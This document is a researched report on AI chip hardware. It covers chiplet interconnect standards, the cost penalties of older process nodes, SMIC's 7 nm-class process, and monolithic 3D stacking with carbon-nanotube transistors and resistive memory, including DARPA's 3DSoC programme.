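If UCIe products meet these targets, they will also meet DARPA's. Reading a bit from the newest HBM takes about 3 picojoules, so a link that uses 0.5 picojoules per bit adds little to the energy of fetching data from memory. Slower UCIe links on advanced packages have targets as low as 0.25 picojoules per bit, and direct vertical connections could use less than 0.05. Die edge matters as much as energy, because a die's side can be at most 33 mm long. AIB could not carry this much data across one side of a die, while UCIe on an advanced package would leave most of the edge free for memory.

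### What UCIe standardises

A group of companies including TSMC, Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft launched the UCIe standard in 2022, and the group had more than 140 members by August 2025, according to The Next Platform's *UCI-Express Cranks Up Chiplet Interconnect Speeds* (2025). The standard has three layers. The physical layer defines the wires and signals, the adapter layer ensures data arrives intact, and the protocol layer determines what the data means. The protocol layer can carry PCIe and CXL, which computers already use to connect processors with other devices, or a company's own format.

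The adapter is necessary because fast links introduce errors. At the top speed of 64 billion transfers a second per wire, UCIe allows one wrong bit in a trillion. A cluster of 64 wires could therefore produce about four errors a second, which the adapter has to detect and correct by having the data resent.

Version 3.0, released in August 2025, doubled the top speed and added functions for managing a whole package. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* describes how one chiplet can load firmware into the others, so they don't each need their own storage. Chiplets can also share a warning wire. When one chiplet gets too hot, it changes the voltage on the wire and all of them slow down. Suppliers have begun to build products based on the standard. Converge Digest's *Alphawave Semi Tapes Out 64 Gbps UCIe Gen3 on TSMC 3nm* reports a tape-out of a full-speed interface with built-in functions for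 testing dies and monitoring each connection.

### Chiplets in current accelerators

Nvidia uses multiple dies mainly to build processors larger than a lithography machine can print as a single die. It describes its Rubin GPU as two dies of the maximum printable size, joined by Nvidia's own link, with 336 billion transistors in total. SemiAnalysis says Rubin also moves I/O into separate chiplets. By keeping the compute dies as large as possible, Nvidia gives up most of the yield benefit of smaller dies but has fewer boundaries within the processor.

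AMD's MI455X is more finely divided. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes eight compute dies, made on TSMC's 2 nm process, that sit on two larger base dies holding cache memory and memory controllers. Separate dies handle I/O. The package has 320 billion transistors. AMD accepts a higher risk of assembly failure in return for better yields on its most expensive silicon. It also replaced the full silicon interposer with small silicon bridges between dies, which avoids the size limit of one large interposer.

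The MI455X, however, does not save much by using older nodes. Its base dies moved from a 7 nm-class process in the previous generation to 3 nm, and its I/O dies also use 3 nm. AMD was willing to pay for newer silicon because feeding data to fast compute dies is demanding. Splitting the chip also affects performance. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* found that compute units on one base die cannot use the 96 megabytes of cache on the other, although AMD's two previous generations allowed this.

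### Why there is no open market yet

Companies still rarely buy chiplets from each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chiplet Standards Aim For Plug-n-Play* (2026) says that all the chiplets in a package come from one company, except for HBM. Electronic Design's *Reflecting on the 2026 Chiplet Summit* (2026) says only that the other chiplets "tend to be from the same source". HBM is the exception because many accelerators need the same kind of memory, so manufacturers can make a standard part in large numbers.

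UCIe lets two chiplets exchange data, but they also have to start up in the right order, use consistent memory addresses, authenticate themselves, and share power and cooling. Buyers and sellers also need a common definition of a known good die. Other standards for these needs are being developed. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, published a first version of a common system architecture in February 2026, based on one donated by Arm. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* calls an open chiplet market a "multi-year journey".

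Selling chiplets will remain commercially risky even with better standards. McLellan argued in 2018 that firms which license circuit designs were not equipped to forecast demand, make chiplets and keep them in stock. A seller must pay for masks before it knows whether anyone will buy the part, and a chiplet with an unusual size or power requirement may suit only a few customers. The military and other small buyers cannot support a chiplet market alone.

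For now, a company with a new accelerator design can try to work with a large chipmaker. AMD offers to combine its own processors with outside chiplets, either I/O dies that follow UCIe or accelerators adapted to AMD's interface (AMD, 2024). AMD's main chiplet then handles power, security and errors for the whole package. This could spare a small company much of the design work, but the company would depend on AMD's prices and schedule and still have to pay for its own chiplet's masks and verification.

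## Why older nodes do AI work less efficiently, and what improves them without stacking

A chip made on an older node needs more silicon and more electricity to do the same calculation. With chips priced at manufacturing cost, a fixed amount of AI arithmetic costs roughly 1.7 times as much at 7 nm as at 3 nm, five times as much at 28 nm and 24 times as much at 90 nm. Factories without EUV machines can recover some density by printing finer lines with DUV light and adapting circuit layouts to the process. Designers can also save energy by moving less data and using numbers with fewer bits, although competitors using 3 nm can do the same.

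### Density and energy at five nodes

TSMC's N3P holds about 224 million transistors per square millimeter. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) calculate 107.7 million for N6, a 7 nm-class process, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, using a phone chip that SemiAnalysis took apart. The relative areas in *Defying Moore*, an article on 12 nm AI chips, imply around 30 million for the 14 nm class, which includes TSMC's 16 and 12 nm processes. The density at 28 nm is about 13 million, the value used in the break-even example.

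Down to about 28 nm, node names were still a fair guide to area. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, fitted curves to Intel's published data and found that a circuit's area shrinks 8.3-fold from 130 to 45 nm, almost exactly the square of 130/45. By the same rule, 90 nm has a density of 1.3 MTr/mm², about a tenth that of 28 nm. Their curves are less reliable for newer processes. They give a 755-fold shrink from 130 to 7 nm, which would put 7 nm at over 400 MTr/mm², about four times the density of N6.

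Energy per operation has fallen much more slowly than area. Sarangi and Baas estimate that it fell fourfold from 130 to 45 nm, where Dennard's rules would have given a 24-fold drop. TSMC's announced savings imply that the same logic at the same speed uses about twice as much energy at 7 nm as at 3 nm, and 4.5 times as much at 16 nm. Jones puts the total reduction from 28 to 2 nm at less than ninefold, which implies that 28 nm logic uses about six times as much energy as 3 nm. If energy fell as quickly from 90 to 28 nm as it did from 130 to 45 nm, 90 nm logic uses about 27 times as much as 3 nm. These ratios are rough, and *Defying Moore* assumes only a threefold difference between 16 and 3 nm.

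They also apply only to logic. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and 0.6 for sending one bit across a chip. Nvidia's H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or about 0.7 picojoules each, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Arithmetic therefore probably accounts for only about a fifth of the chip's energy. Much of the rest goes into moving data, and smaller transistors reduce that energy less.

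### The cost of the same computation

In 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared nodes by the price of a chip plus the cost of running it. CSET's *AI Chips* concluded that older AI chips raise this total at least tenfold, mainly because of their electricity use. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020) assumed that a chip lasts three years. It counted everything at 16 nm or below as state of the art, so the tenfold increase applies to considerably older chips.

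3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* explains that the model starts with a hypothetical 610 mm² chip at 5 nm with 90.7 billion transistors and enlarges it for each older node. According to *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, the chip cost $331 at 16 nm, $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Moving from 7 to 5 nm therefore didn't make the chip cheaper to buy, so any saving had to come from electricity.

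Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that CSET priced 90 nm wafers too low and 5 nm wafers too high. CSET wrote off about 25 percent of a factory's remaining value each year, whereas TSMC writes off equipment evenly over five years. CSET also assumed the same profit margin at every node, but foundries keep part of the saving as profit once the equipment is written off. Correcting both errors would make old nodes look even worse compared with new ones.

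The table below repeats the calculation with newer inputs. The fixed amount of work is what one 800 mm² die of 3 nm logic can do in three years at 500 watts. Each older node uses enough dies to match that die's transistor count, running at the same clock speed. The wafer prices are $20,000 at 3 nm, CSET's 2020 figures for 7 and 16 nm, and assumed prices of $3,000 at 28 nm and $2,000 at 90 nm. Each wafer yields 45 good dies, and electricity costs an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

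| Node | Density, MTr/mm² | Dies needed | Energy per operation (3 nm = 1) | Silicon | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1.3 | 172 | 27 | $7,660 | $28,350 | $36,010 |
| 28 nm | 13 | 17 | 6 | $1,150 | $6,300 | $7,450 |
| 14 nm class | 30 | 7.5 | 4.5 | $660 | $4,730 | $5,390 |
| 7 nm | 108 | 2.1 | 2 | $430 | $2,100 | $2,530 |
| 3 nm | 224 | 1 | 1 | $440 | $1,050 | $1,490 |

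CSET's tenfold cost penalty still holds at 90 nm, but 28 nm costs only five times as much as 3 nm, and 7 nm costs less than twice as much. The penalty at 90 nm is larger than the table shows, because the 172 dies also need packages, boards and network connections, and 90 nm transistors could not reach the clock speed of a modern accelerator.

Buyers, however, pay far more than manufacturing cost. At the same electricity price, a $40,000 Nvidia B300 that draws 1,400 watts uses about $2,900 of electricity in three years, or 7 percent of the combined cost of chip and electricity. Huawei's Ascend 950DT is made on SMIC's N+3, a 7 nm-class process, and Epoch AI assumes it sells for about $20,000. Matching the B300's peak four-bit speed would take 6.75 of them, for $135,000 in all. If each draws a kilowatt, electricity adds $14,000 over three years, and the total is about 3.5 times the B300's.

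The process explains little of that difference. The B300 has about twice the logic area, and its 5 nm-class process is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from circuit design, clock speed and power. The two chips also offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so the Ascend may compete better on work limited by memory bandwidth. A 3.4-fold gap in arithmetic per dollar equals about three years of progress, since Epoch AI found that the AI chips companies bought between 2023 and 2025 improved on this measure by about 49 percent a year.

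*Defying Moore* estimates how much a newer node helps when memory limits part of the work:

speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

Each r is the share of running time that depends on memory bandwidth, arithmetic or delay, and each s is how much faster that part becomes. Going from 12 to 3 nm, the article assumes no change in bandwidth and 14.5 times as much arithmetic, from 6.7 times as many units running 2.2 times as fast. One of its options for the delay speedup is the square root of 6.7, or 2.6. On Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU, the language model BERT spent 25 percent of its time on bandwidth, 72 percent on arithmetic and 3 percent on delay. Dividing each share by its speedup gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.01), or about 3.2. The article's own figure for language models is at most 2.9 from 12 to 3 nm, and 1.45 from 7 to 3 nm.

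The speedup depends on the workload. If arithmetic took 90 percent of the time and bandwidth the rest, it would be 6.2. Serving many users at once increases the share of time spent on arithmetic, so the article probably understates the value of a new node for operators who do this.

### Printing finer lines with DUV light

A single DUV exposure can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. Double patterning halves that distance. The factory coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two strips of film that serve as the pattern for etching. Repeating the coating and removal, which is called quadruple patterning, produces four strips for each original line.

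Ahmad and Wagner found signs of both methods in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that uses N+3. SMIC appears to print lines 128 nm apart and divide the spacing by four to make the transistors' fins, the upright strips of silicon that carry current. The lowest wiring layer's 32.5 nm spacing also requires quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. TSMC's N6 has no wiring layer that needs quadruple patterning.

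These methods produce only long parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into usable pieces. Each mask must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in maturity or cost.

Poor yield would add to that cost. In Epoch AI's example for an earlier SMIC process, a 400 mm² die has a yield of 35 percent, compared with 77 percent at the defect density implied for Blackwell. Halving the assumed yield at 7 nm would double the silicon cost in the table above and raise the total from 1.7 to 2.0 times that of 3 nm.

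### How SMIC reached N+3, and what could follow

SMIC also increased density by changing transistors and layouts together, which engineers call design-technology co-optimisation. Logic cells sit in rows of fixed height, and their width depends on the distance between transistor gates. If designers keep the same arrangement of cells, density is inversely proportional to height times gate spacing. Moving from N+2 to N+3 reduced the height from 252 to 228 nm and the gate spacing from 63 to 57 nm. Each cell's area is therefore 18 percent smaller, and density is 22 percent higher.

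| Process | Cell height | Gate spacing | Density, MTr/mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 | in phones since 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 108 | in production |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 | in production |
| SMIC N+4 | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 | estimate |
| SMIC N+5 | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 | estimate |

N+3 uses only two fins per transistor, which makes cells shorter but reduces the current they can drive. It places each gate's contact directly above the transistor, while N6 places it beside the transistor. Like N6, it leaves a narrower gap between neighbouring cells. Cells that close together affect each other's electrical behaviour, and the PDK has to model this accurately. TSMC offers a second set of cells with three fins for the paths that limit clock speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin set in the Kirin 9030.

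The smaller cells shrank the chip's medium-sized processor cores by about 22 percent from the previous generation and its cache blocks by about 18 percent. The smallest cores did 45 percent more integer work per watt, but the medium-sized ones did 7 percent less. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner blame both the process and Huawei's core designs for the difference.

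Wire spacing in one layer is a poor measure of a process. N+3's lowest wires are closer together than those in Intel's current 18A processors, which have a spacing of 36 nm, but 18A is much denser overall. Intel can space its front wires more loosely because it supplies power from the back of the wafer.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+4 would increase density by about 21 percent, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 percent. SMIC would have to fit each cell around four wiring tracks instead of five, and probably use quadruple patterning on at least one more layer. Each change is plausible alone, but together they would leave less room for manufacturing errors, and N+4 would probably take longer to develop than N+3 did. For N+5, SMIC could move power wiring and some contacts to the back of the wafer. This would match the density of one of Intel's 18A cell libraries, but with a much more expensive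 process.

N+4 will matter less for Huawei's accelerators than larger packages. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to move to N+4, and Huawei promises that the chip will have four times the performance of the 950. If N+4 raises density by 20 percent, the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from other sources, mainly larger dies or more of them. TSMC's process should still be about twice as dense then. Huawei also plans to stack logic, but not in its accelerators until 2030.

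### On-chip memory, architecture and number formats

A chip uses less energy if it keeps a model's weights next to the arithmetic units. By Ma and Patterson's figures, reading an eight-bit weight from HBM takes about 24 picojoules, while sending it across the chip takes about 5. This saving is available at any node, but on-chip memory takes up a lot of area. The Kirin 9030's last-level cache stores about 3.2 megabytes per mm². At that density, a 400 mm² die filled entirely with memory would hold 1.3 gigabytes, and a 120-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter would need about 45 such dies.

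Changing the architecture can save more energy. In a general-purpose processor, most of the energy of an arithmetic operation goes into fetching instructions and data. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) describes Google's alternative, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The chip uses each number it fetches more than 100 times, which cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold. That exceeds the saving from moving logic from 28 to 3 nm. However, the chip handles irregular calculations poorly.

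Using shorter numbers helps in a similar way. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from eight bits to four shrinks it to about a quarter of its size, as much as two traditional node steps would. It also halves the memory traffic. The National Academies report that the move from 32 to 4 bits has helped reduce processing overhead to below 10 percent. The model loses some accuracy, and developers may have to retrain it.

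*Defying Moore* combines these ideas in Galileo, a 12 nm design that outperformed Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100 in simulation. The result suggests that a good design can make up for one or two nodes, but nobody has shown this on a manufactured chip. Nvidia and Google already use matrix units and short numbers, so a company on an older node gains an advantage only from ideas they have not adopted.

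### AI work that suits mature nodes

SMIC's results do not apply to mature nodes. Its N+3 process is nearly nine times as dense as a typical 28 nm process and uses finned transistors and quadruple patterning, which a 28 nm factory lacks. Evidence that 7 nm-class chips can run large language models therefore does not show that 28 nm chips can do so affordably. The cheap masks and simple design rules of mature nodes also do not carry over to N+3.

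Mature nodes suit small models in cheap devices. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (2023) describes a class of very low-power chips for recognising wake words, processing speech and reading small sensors. Their models can fit in on-chip memory, and the chips are idle most of the time. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021) notes that smaller nodes increased static power, which a chip uses even when idle. Newer processes may also lack features of older ones, such as embedded flash, which keeps a model's weights without power but is hard to make below 28 nm.

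Data-centre chips have also been built on a mature node. Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, used a 28 nm process and performed up to 92 trillion eight-bit operations a second at a rated 75 watts. Google measured it at 15 to 30 times the speed of the processors and GPUs of the time. Nvidia's B300 performs about eight times as many operations per watt, partly because it uses four-bit numbers. The TPU's slow memory would be a greater weakness with today's models. It delivered 34 gigabytes a second, so reading 60 gigabytes of weights once would take almost two seconds, compared with less than a hundredth of a second on the B300.

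IBM's NorthPole chip uses no external memory. It is made on a 12 nm process, which is older but not mature. On an image-recognition test, IBM found that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process. However, NorthPole has only 224 megabytes of on-chip memory, so even a model with a few billion parameters has to be spread over several chips.

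## Building memory and logic in layers on one wafer

On a flat chip, more memory leaves less room for arithmetic units, which is why IBM's NorthPole holds so little data. Monolithic 3D integration avoids this by building more layers of memory and transistors on top of finished circuits on the same wafer. The layers are very close together and have many connections between them, so a chip can read far more data at once even if its transistors are large and slow. In 2017 DARPA hoped that a 90 nm chip built this way could deliver 50 times the performance of a flat 7 nm chip at the same power. The best measured result so far, from December 2025, is a fourfold gain over a flat chip made on the same older process.

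### Adding layers without damaging the ones below

A factory first makes ordinary silicon transistors and the lower layers of metal wiring. After that, it has to avoid high temperatures, which would ruin the wires. Growing good crystalline silicon and making fast transistors from it normally takes about 1,000 °C, but the usual limit for anything above the first layer is 400 °C, according to *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026). SkyWater's process for the December 2025 chip stays at or below 415 °C, so the upper layers use carbon-nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which don't need high heat. The factory builds these devices among the upper metal layers, covers each layer with insulator, and connects it to the circuits below through small vertical wires.

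Lithography aligns each new layer with the one beneath it, so the vertical wires can be very close together. *RevaMp3D* (Mansouri Ghiasi, Sadrosadati and colleagues, 2022) gives a spacing of less than 100 nm, compared with 0.3 to 10 micrometres for hybrid bonding, which joins finished wafers, and 2.6 to 25 micrometres for metal-filled holes that run through whole dies. A square millimetre has room for 100 million connections at 100 nm, but 10,000 at 10 micrometres. On a 90 nm process, where ordinary wires are a few hundred nanometres apart, the number is closer to 10 million.

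### Nanotube transistors and resistive memory

In a carbon-nanotube transistor, current flows through a row of carbon cylinders instead of through silicon. *Hyperdimensional Computing Nanosystem* (2018) gives their diameter as 1 to 2 nm. A voltage on the gate controls such a thin channel well, and electrons move through it easily, so the transistor can switch quickly at a low voltage. The factory can deposit ready-made nanotubes on top of the finished circuits instead of growing a crystal there, and complete the transistor at 250 °C or less.

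Yu, Srimani and Shulaker (2024), in *Overcoming Ambient Drift and Negative-Bias Temperature Instability in Foundry Carbon Nanotube Transistors*, describe building carbon nanotube transistors between the seventh and eighth metal layers of a foundry wafer. Engineers first embed a tungsten gate and cover it with about 7 nm of insulating oxide. They then spread nanotubes over the surface, burn away the unwanted ones with an oxygen plasma, and add a metal contact at each end of the channel. Finally, they seal the transistor against air at up to 400 °C.

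About one nanotube in 10,000 is metallic, so the transistor's gate cannot switch it off. The test transistors had 20 to 50 nanotubes per micrometre of width. A transistor one micrometre wide with 35 nanotubes has a 0.35 percent chance of containing a metallic one, so about 3,500 would leak in a circuit with a million of these transistors.

Resistive memory (RRAM) is simpler. Each cell is a thin layer of oxide between two metal electrodes. The cells in *A Rapid-prototyping CMOS-RRAM Integration Strategy* (2025) have 5 nm of hafnium oxynitride between two 50 nm layers of titanium nitride. A voltage pulse pushes some oxygen atoms out of place and leaves a narrow conducting path, which lowers the cell's resistance. A pulse of the opposite polarity breaks the path. The cell keeps its state without power, and the chip reads it by applying a smaller voltage and measuring the current.

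Each cell in a memory array also needs a transistor to select it. In a conventional RRAM chip these transistors are in the silicon, so the array takes up silicon area even though its cells sit higher up. Nanotube transistors can select the cells from an upper layer, which leaves the silicon under the array free for other circuits. *Lab-to-Fab Monolithic 3D Integrated Carbon Nanotube Transistors* (Yu, 2024) compared the two arrangements on the same SkyWater wafers. Cells with nanotube selectors matched those with silicon selectors in area, read power, write speed and energy, endurance, and how long they kept data.

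### When wider access to memory helps

Suppose a language model has 16 billion weights of eight bits each. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads all 16 gigabytes and performs 32 billion operations. If it reads and calculates at the same time, the slower activity sets the pace:

time = max(bytes / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed).

Mansouri Ghiasi and colleagues assume a memory bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes a second for a processor with six stacks of HBM, and up to 16 terabytes a second for N3XT, a proposed monolithic design with 64 layers of resistive memory. Google's first TPU, built at 28 nm, performed 92 trillion arithmetic operations a second. A 90 nm chip of similar size has about a tenth of the transistors, so it might perform 10 trillion. A 7 nm chip, with roughly 80 times the density of 90 nm, might perform 800 trillion.

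| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Operations per second | One token for one user | Reading a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm, flat | 1.5 TB/s | 10 trillion | 10.7 ms | 3,200 ms |
| 7 nm, flat | 1.5 TB/s | 800 trillion | 10.7 ms | 40 ms |
| 90 nm, monolithic 3D | 16 TB/s | 10 trillion | 3.2 ms | 3,200 ms |
| 7 nm, monolithic 3D | 16 TB/s | 800 trillion | 1.0 ms | 40 ms |

With one user, a flat chip is no faster at 7 nm than at 90 nm, because both versions spend their time waiting for data from memory. A stacked 90 nm chip is more than three times as fast as the flat 7 nm one. Processing the prompt uses each weight 1,000 times, so arithmetic limits the speed. Stacking doesn't help there, and the 7 nm chip is 80 times faster than the 90 nm one.

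The stacked 90 nm chip also loses its advantage if four users share each reading of the weights. It then needs 12.8 milliseconds per step, while the flat 7 nm chip still needs 10.7. Each conversation also has its own data to read from memory, which would help the stacked chip somewhat. But today's HBM is faster than the kind assumed here. With the 8 terabytes a second of Nvidia's B300, a flat 7 nm chip would need only 2 milliseconds per token and would be faster than the stacked chip even with a single user.

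Stacking also saves energy. Mansouri Ghiasi and colleagues assume that reading a bit from stacked memory takes 0.8 picojoules, about a quarter of what the newest HBM needs. In their simulations of 20 programs and 7 mixtures of programs, the monolithic design was on average 4.0 times as fast as a flat system with ordinary memory modules and 2.8 times as fast as one with HBM. All three systems had the same 4 GHz processor cores, so the speedups reflect only the difference in memory and don't account for the slower transistors of an old node.

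Once memory was that fast, it no longer limited the processor much. Giving the stacked design an ideal memory, with a delay of one clock cycle and unlimited bandwidth, made it only 23 percent faster. Mansouri Ghiasi and colleagues gained more by redesigning the processor. They removed the shared cache and used the space to process more instructions at once, among other changes, which raised the lead over the flat system from 4.0 to 7.1 times.

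The benefit varied with the task. An ordinary Intel processor spent 62 percent of its time waiting for main memory when running the image-recognition network YOLO, so faster memory could make YOLO run at most 1/(1 − 0.62), or 2.6, times as fast. The processor spent only 14 percent of its time waiting during a matrix multiplication, which could run at most 1.16 times as fast.

### DARPA's 3DSoC programme

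In September 2017 DARPA asked for proposals for a programme called Three Dimensional Monolithic System-on-a-Chip (3DSoC). DARPA's *3DSoC* describes the plan to put logic, memory and input/output on one die with "a legacy lithography node" and still beat leading-edge chips. Or-Bach (2017), in *DARPA Calls For 50X Improvement in SoC*, quotes the formal target: after three and a half years, the technology should be capable of more than 50 times the performance of flat 7 nm chips at the same power. Or-Bach reckoned that normal scaling would bring a threefold improvement at best.

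The target followed small preliminary projects, which DARPA calls seedlings, at several universities. Bill Chappell told IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that the projects had shown a stack of dense memory and logic would, for many applications, outperform a 7 nm processor next to a memory block. He also thought the many smaller US factories that cannot make advanced chips could supply the military with good ones if they learned to stack.

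The apparent advantage depends on that memory block. In the example above, the stacked 90 nm chip is 3.3 times as fast as a flat 7 nm chip with HBM. If the flat chip used ordinary memory modules at 102 gigabytes a second, as in the simulations, it would take 157 milliseconds per token, and the stacked chip would be 49 times as fast. A factor of 50 was therefore conceivable for a task with little arithmetic and a competing chip with slow memory, but it was never realistic for AI work in general. This calculation also ignores power.

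The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the project, with Stanford University and SkyWater. At $61 million, it was the largest award in the first round of the Electronics Resurgence Initiative, according to SkyWater. The team first had to turn a university method into one that a commercial factory could repeat. By July 2019 it had moved the complete process to SkyWater's 200 mm production line, as SkyWater's *DARPA 3DSoC Initiative Completes First Year* (2019) reports. That month MIT's Max Shulaker showed engineers a newly finished wafer and called it the first monolithic 3D chip made in a foundry. StatNano (2019) describes the chip as one layer of nanotube transistors and one of resistive memory, with dense vertical connections between them.

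The second phase began in 2020 and focused on manufacturing quality, yield, performance and density. By then the team had made hardware with a RISC-V processor core and ordinary on-chip memory, and was developing a PDK for selected customers, according to I-Connect007's *SkyWater and MIT Begin Second Phase of DARPA-funded 3DSoC Program* (2020). In April 2021, DARPA (2021) still stated a goal of 50 times the computing performance.

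The programme produced a working foundry process, but there is no sign that it reached the target. No published measurement appears to compare a 3DSoC chip with a 7 nm one, and DARPA's programme page lists only goals. Yu's 2024 comparison showed only that nanotube selectors could replace silicon ones without making the memory worse. Yu projected that new designs based on this result would improve energy-delay product (energy use multiplied by running time) more than fivefold over flat chips with resistive memory. DARPA (2025) counts 3DSoC among the forerunners of NGMM, its later programme for advanced packaging.

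### The chip of December 2025

A team from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and SkyWater presented the first clear performance gain from a foundry-made chip of this kind at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM) in December 2025. The chip combines silicon transistors, resistive memory and nanotube transistors on SkyWater's 90/130 nm process. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) reports four times the read bandwidth and four times the compute throughput of a flat chip with silicon transistors and resistive memory, at the same area and latency.

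The gain comes from moving the sense amplifiers, which detect the small current from a memory cell and turn it into a 0 or a 1. On a flat chip, the selecting transistors fill the silicon under the memory array, so the sense amplifiers have to go around its edge. The team moved the selecting transistors up into the nanotube layer and put the sense amplifiers under the array, where there is room for more of them. The chip can then read more cells at once. Each read takes as long as before but delivers four times as much data, and the logic next to the array can do four times as much work.

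The much larger numbers published with the result have a different basis. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports a gain of "roughly an order of magnitude" across tests and simulations combined. Tom's Hardware's *First truly 3D chip fabbed at US foundry* reports the two separately.

| Gain | What improves | Basis |
|---|---|---|
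| 4× | read bandwidth and compute throughput | tests of the manufactured chip |
| up to 12× | AI workloads, some derived from Meta's LLaMA models | simulations of chips with more layers |
| 100× to 1,000× | energy-delay product | projection for future designs |

Energy-delay product makes gains look large because it multiplies the energy a task uses by the time it takes. A chip that halves both improves the product fourfold, and a 1,000-fold improvement can come from cutting each by a factor of only about 32. DARPA's old target was even more ambitious by this measure, at 2,500-fold, because a task that runs 50 times faster at the same power also uses a fiftieth of the energy.

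The fourfold gain is also relative to a flat chip made with the same old process and the same kind of memory. If arithmetic speed is proportional to density, a chip with four times the throughput of a flat 90 nm design does about a twentieth as much arithmetic as a 7 nm chip of equal size. Even with the simulated twelvefold gain, it would do about a seventh as much on work limited by arithmetic. The result is good evidence that stacking improves the performance of chips made in an old factory, but it provides little evidence about whether such a chip could compete with an Nvidia accelerator. To compete, the chip would also need far more memory than the prototype holds.

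### What stands in the way of a product

Nanotube transistors are less uniform than silicon ones. The number of tubes in each channel varies, which changes the current and the speed of the circuit. Shrinking the transistors makes this worse because smaller ones have fewer tubes. If the tubes land at random, the number in a transistor will typically differ from the average by about 17 percent when the average is 35, and by about 32 percent when it is 10.

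Nanotube transistors also change with time. Yu and colleagues left transistors in air for 90 days and found that their turn-on voltage had shifted by about 450 millivolts, mainly because of moisture. A silicon nitride coating cut the shift to about 54 millivolts. Switching the transistors on causes a further shift, because charge gets trapped where the nanotubes meet the oxide. That boundary has about 1,000 times as many traps as in a typical silicon transistor. At 125 °C with a constant 1.2 volts on the gate, the shift passed 100 millivolts within about a tenth of a second.

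Real circuits switch on and off, which gives the trapped charge time to escape. With the voltage on a fifth of the time, the transistors lasted more than 10,000 times as long. That is still only about 17 minutes of accumulated stress, up from a tenth of a second, and a data-centre chip has to work for years. The true lifetime may be much greater, because the pulsed tests ran for only roughly 17 minutes. Designers can also choose a lower voltage or circuits that tolerate a larger shift. Nobody has yet shown that a large nanotube processor stays reliable under these conditions.

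Resistive memory wears out when a chip writes to it often. The N3XT design spreads writes over many cells, which its developers calculate would let the memory last at least 10 years. Resistive memory is well suited to running a trained model, because the chip stores the weights once and then only reads them. It is less suited to holding the data for each conversation, because the chip adds to that data with every token. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) argues that this type of stacked memory keeps most of its usual drawbacks, so chips will still need other kinds of memory.

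Heat limits how many layers of logic a chip can have. A second layer as active as the first doubles the heat that must leave through the same surface, and *Thermal Heating in ReRAM Crossbar Arrays* (2022) notes that stacking memory arrays also raises heat density. Manufacturers choose the insulators between the wires to keep signals fast, but these insulators conduct heat poorly, which makes the problem worse. Carnegie Mellon University's *Innovations in 3D integration* describes work on insulators that conduct heat better and on supplying upper layers with steady power.

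Cost may be the hardest problem. Manufacturers can't throw away a faulty layer in a monolithic stack on its own, as they can a bad chiplet, so it spoils everything beneath it. If each of 64 layers had a 99 percent chance of being good, only 53 percent of the stacks would work, unless spare cells could replace the faulty ones. The layers also have to be added one after another, which keeps each wafer in the factory longer. Intel sold memory with cells above finished silicon in its Optane products, but gave them up in 2022.

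Designers now have a PDK for the SkyWater process, but they still need software that assigns each block to a layer and predicts how the layers heat and interfere with one another.

### Other materials for the upper layers

Silicon may be a better material for the upper layers than nanotubes. In May 2026 a team led by Qing Cao at the University of Illinois reported a way to add crystalline silicon without high temperatures. They peel a film of silicon no more than 10 nm thick from another wafer and press it onto the finished circuits with a roller, at no more than 200 °C. Making a transistor normally involves adding impurities to different parts of the silicon at more than 600 °C. Cao's team adds them uniformly before the transfer and uses a type of transistor that works without separately treated regions.

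The team built three layers of 625 transistors each. O'Boyle reports that the transistors carried about as much current as ordinary silicon ones, and at least three to four times as much as stacked transistors made from other materials. Between 98 and 100 percent of them worked. That yield is high for a university laboratory but far too low for a product, because at 98 percent, only 89 percent of six-transistor memory cells would work. The researchers are preparing to move the process to a foundry.

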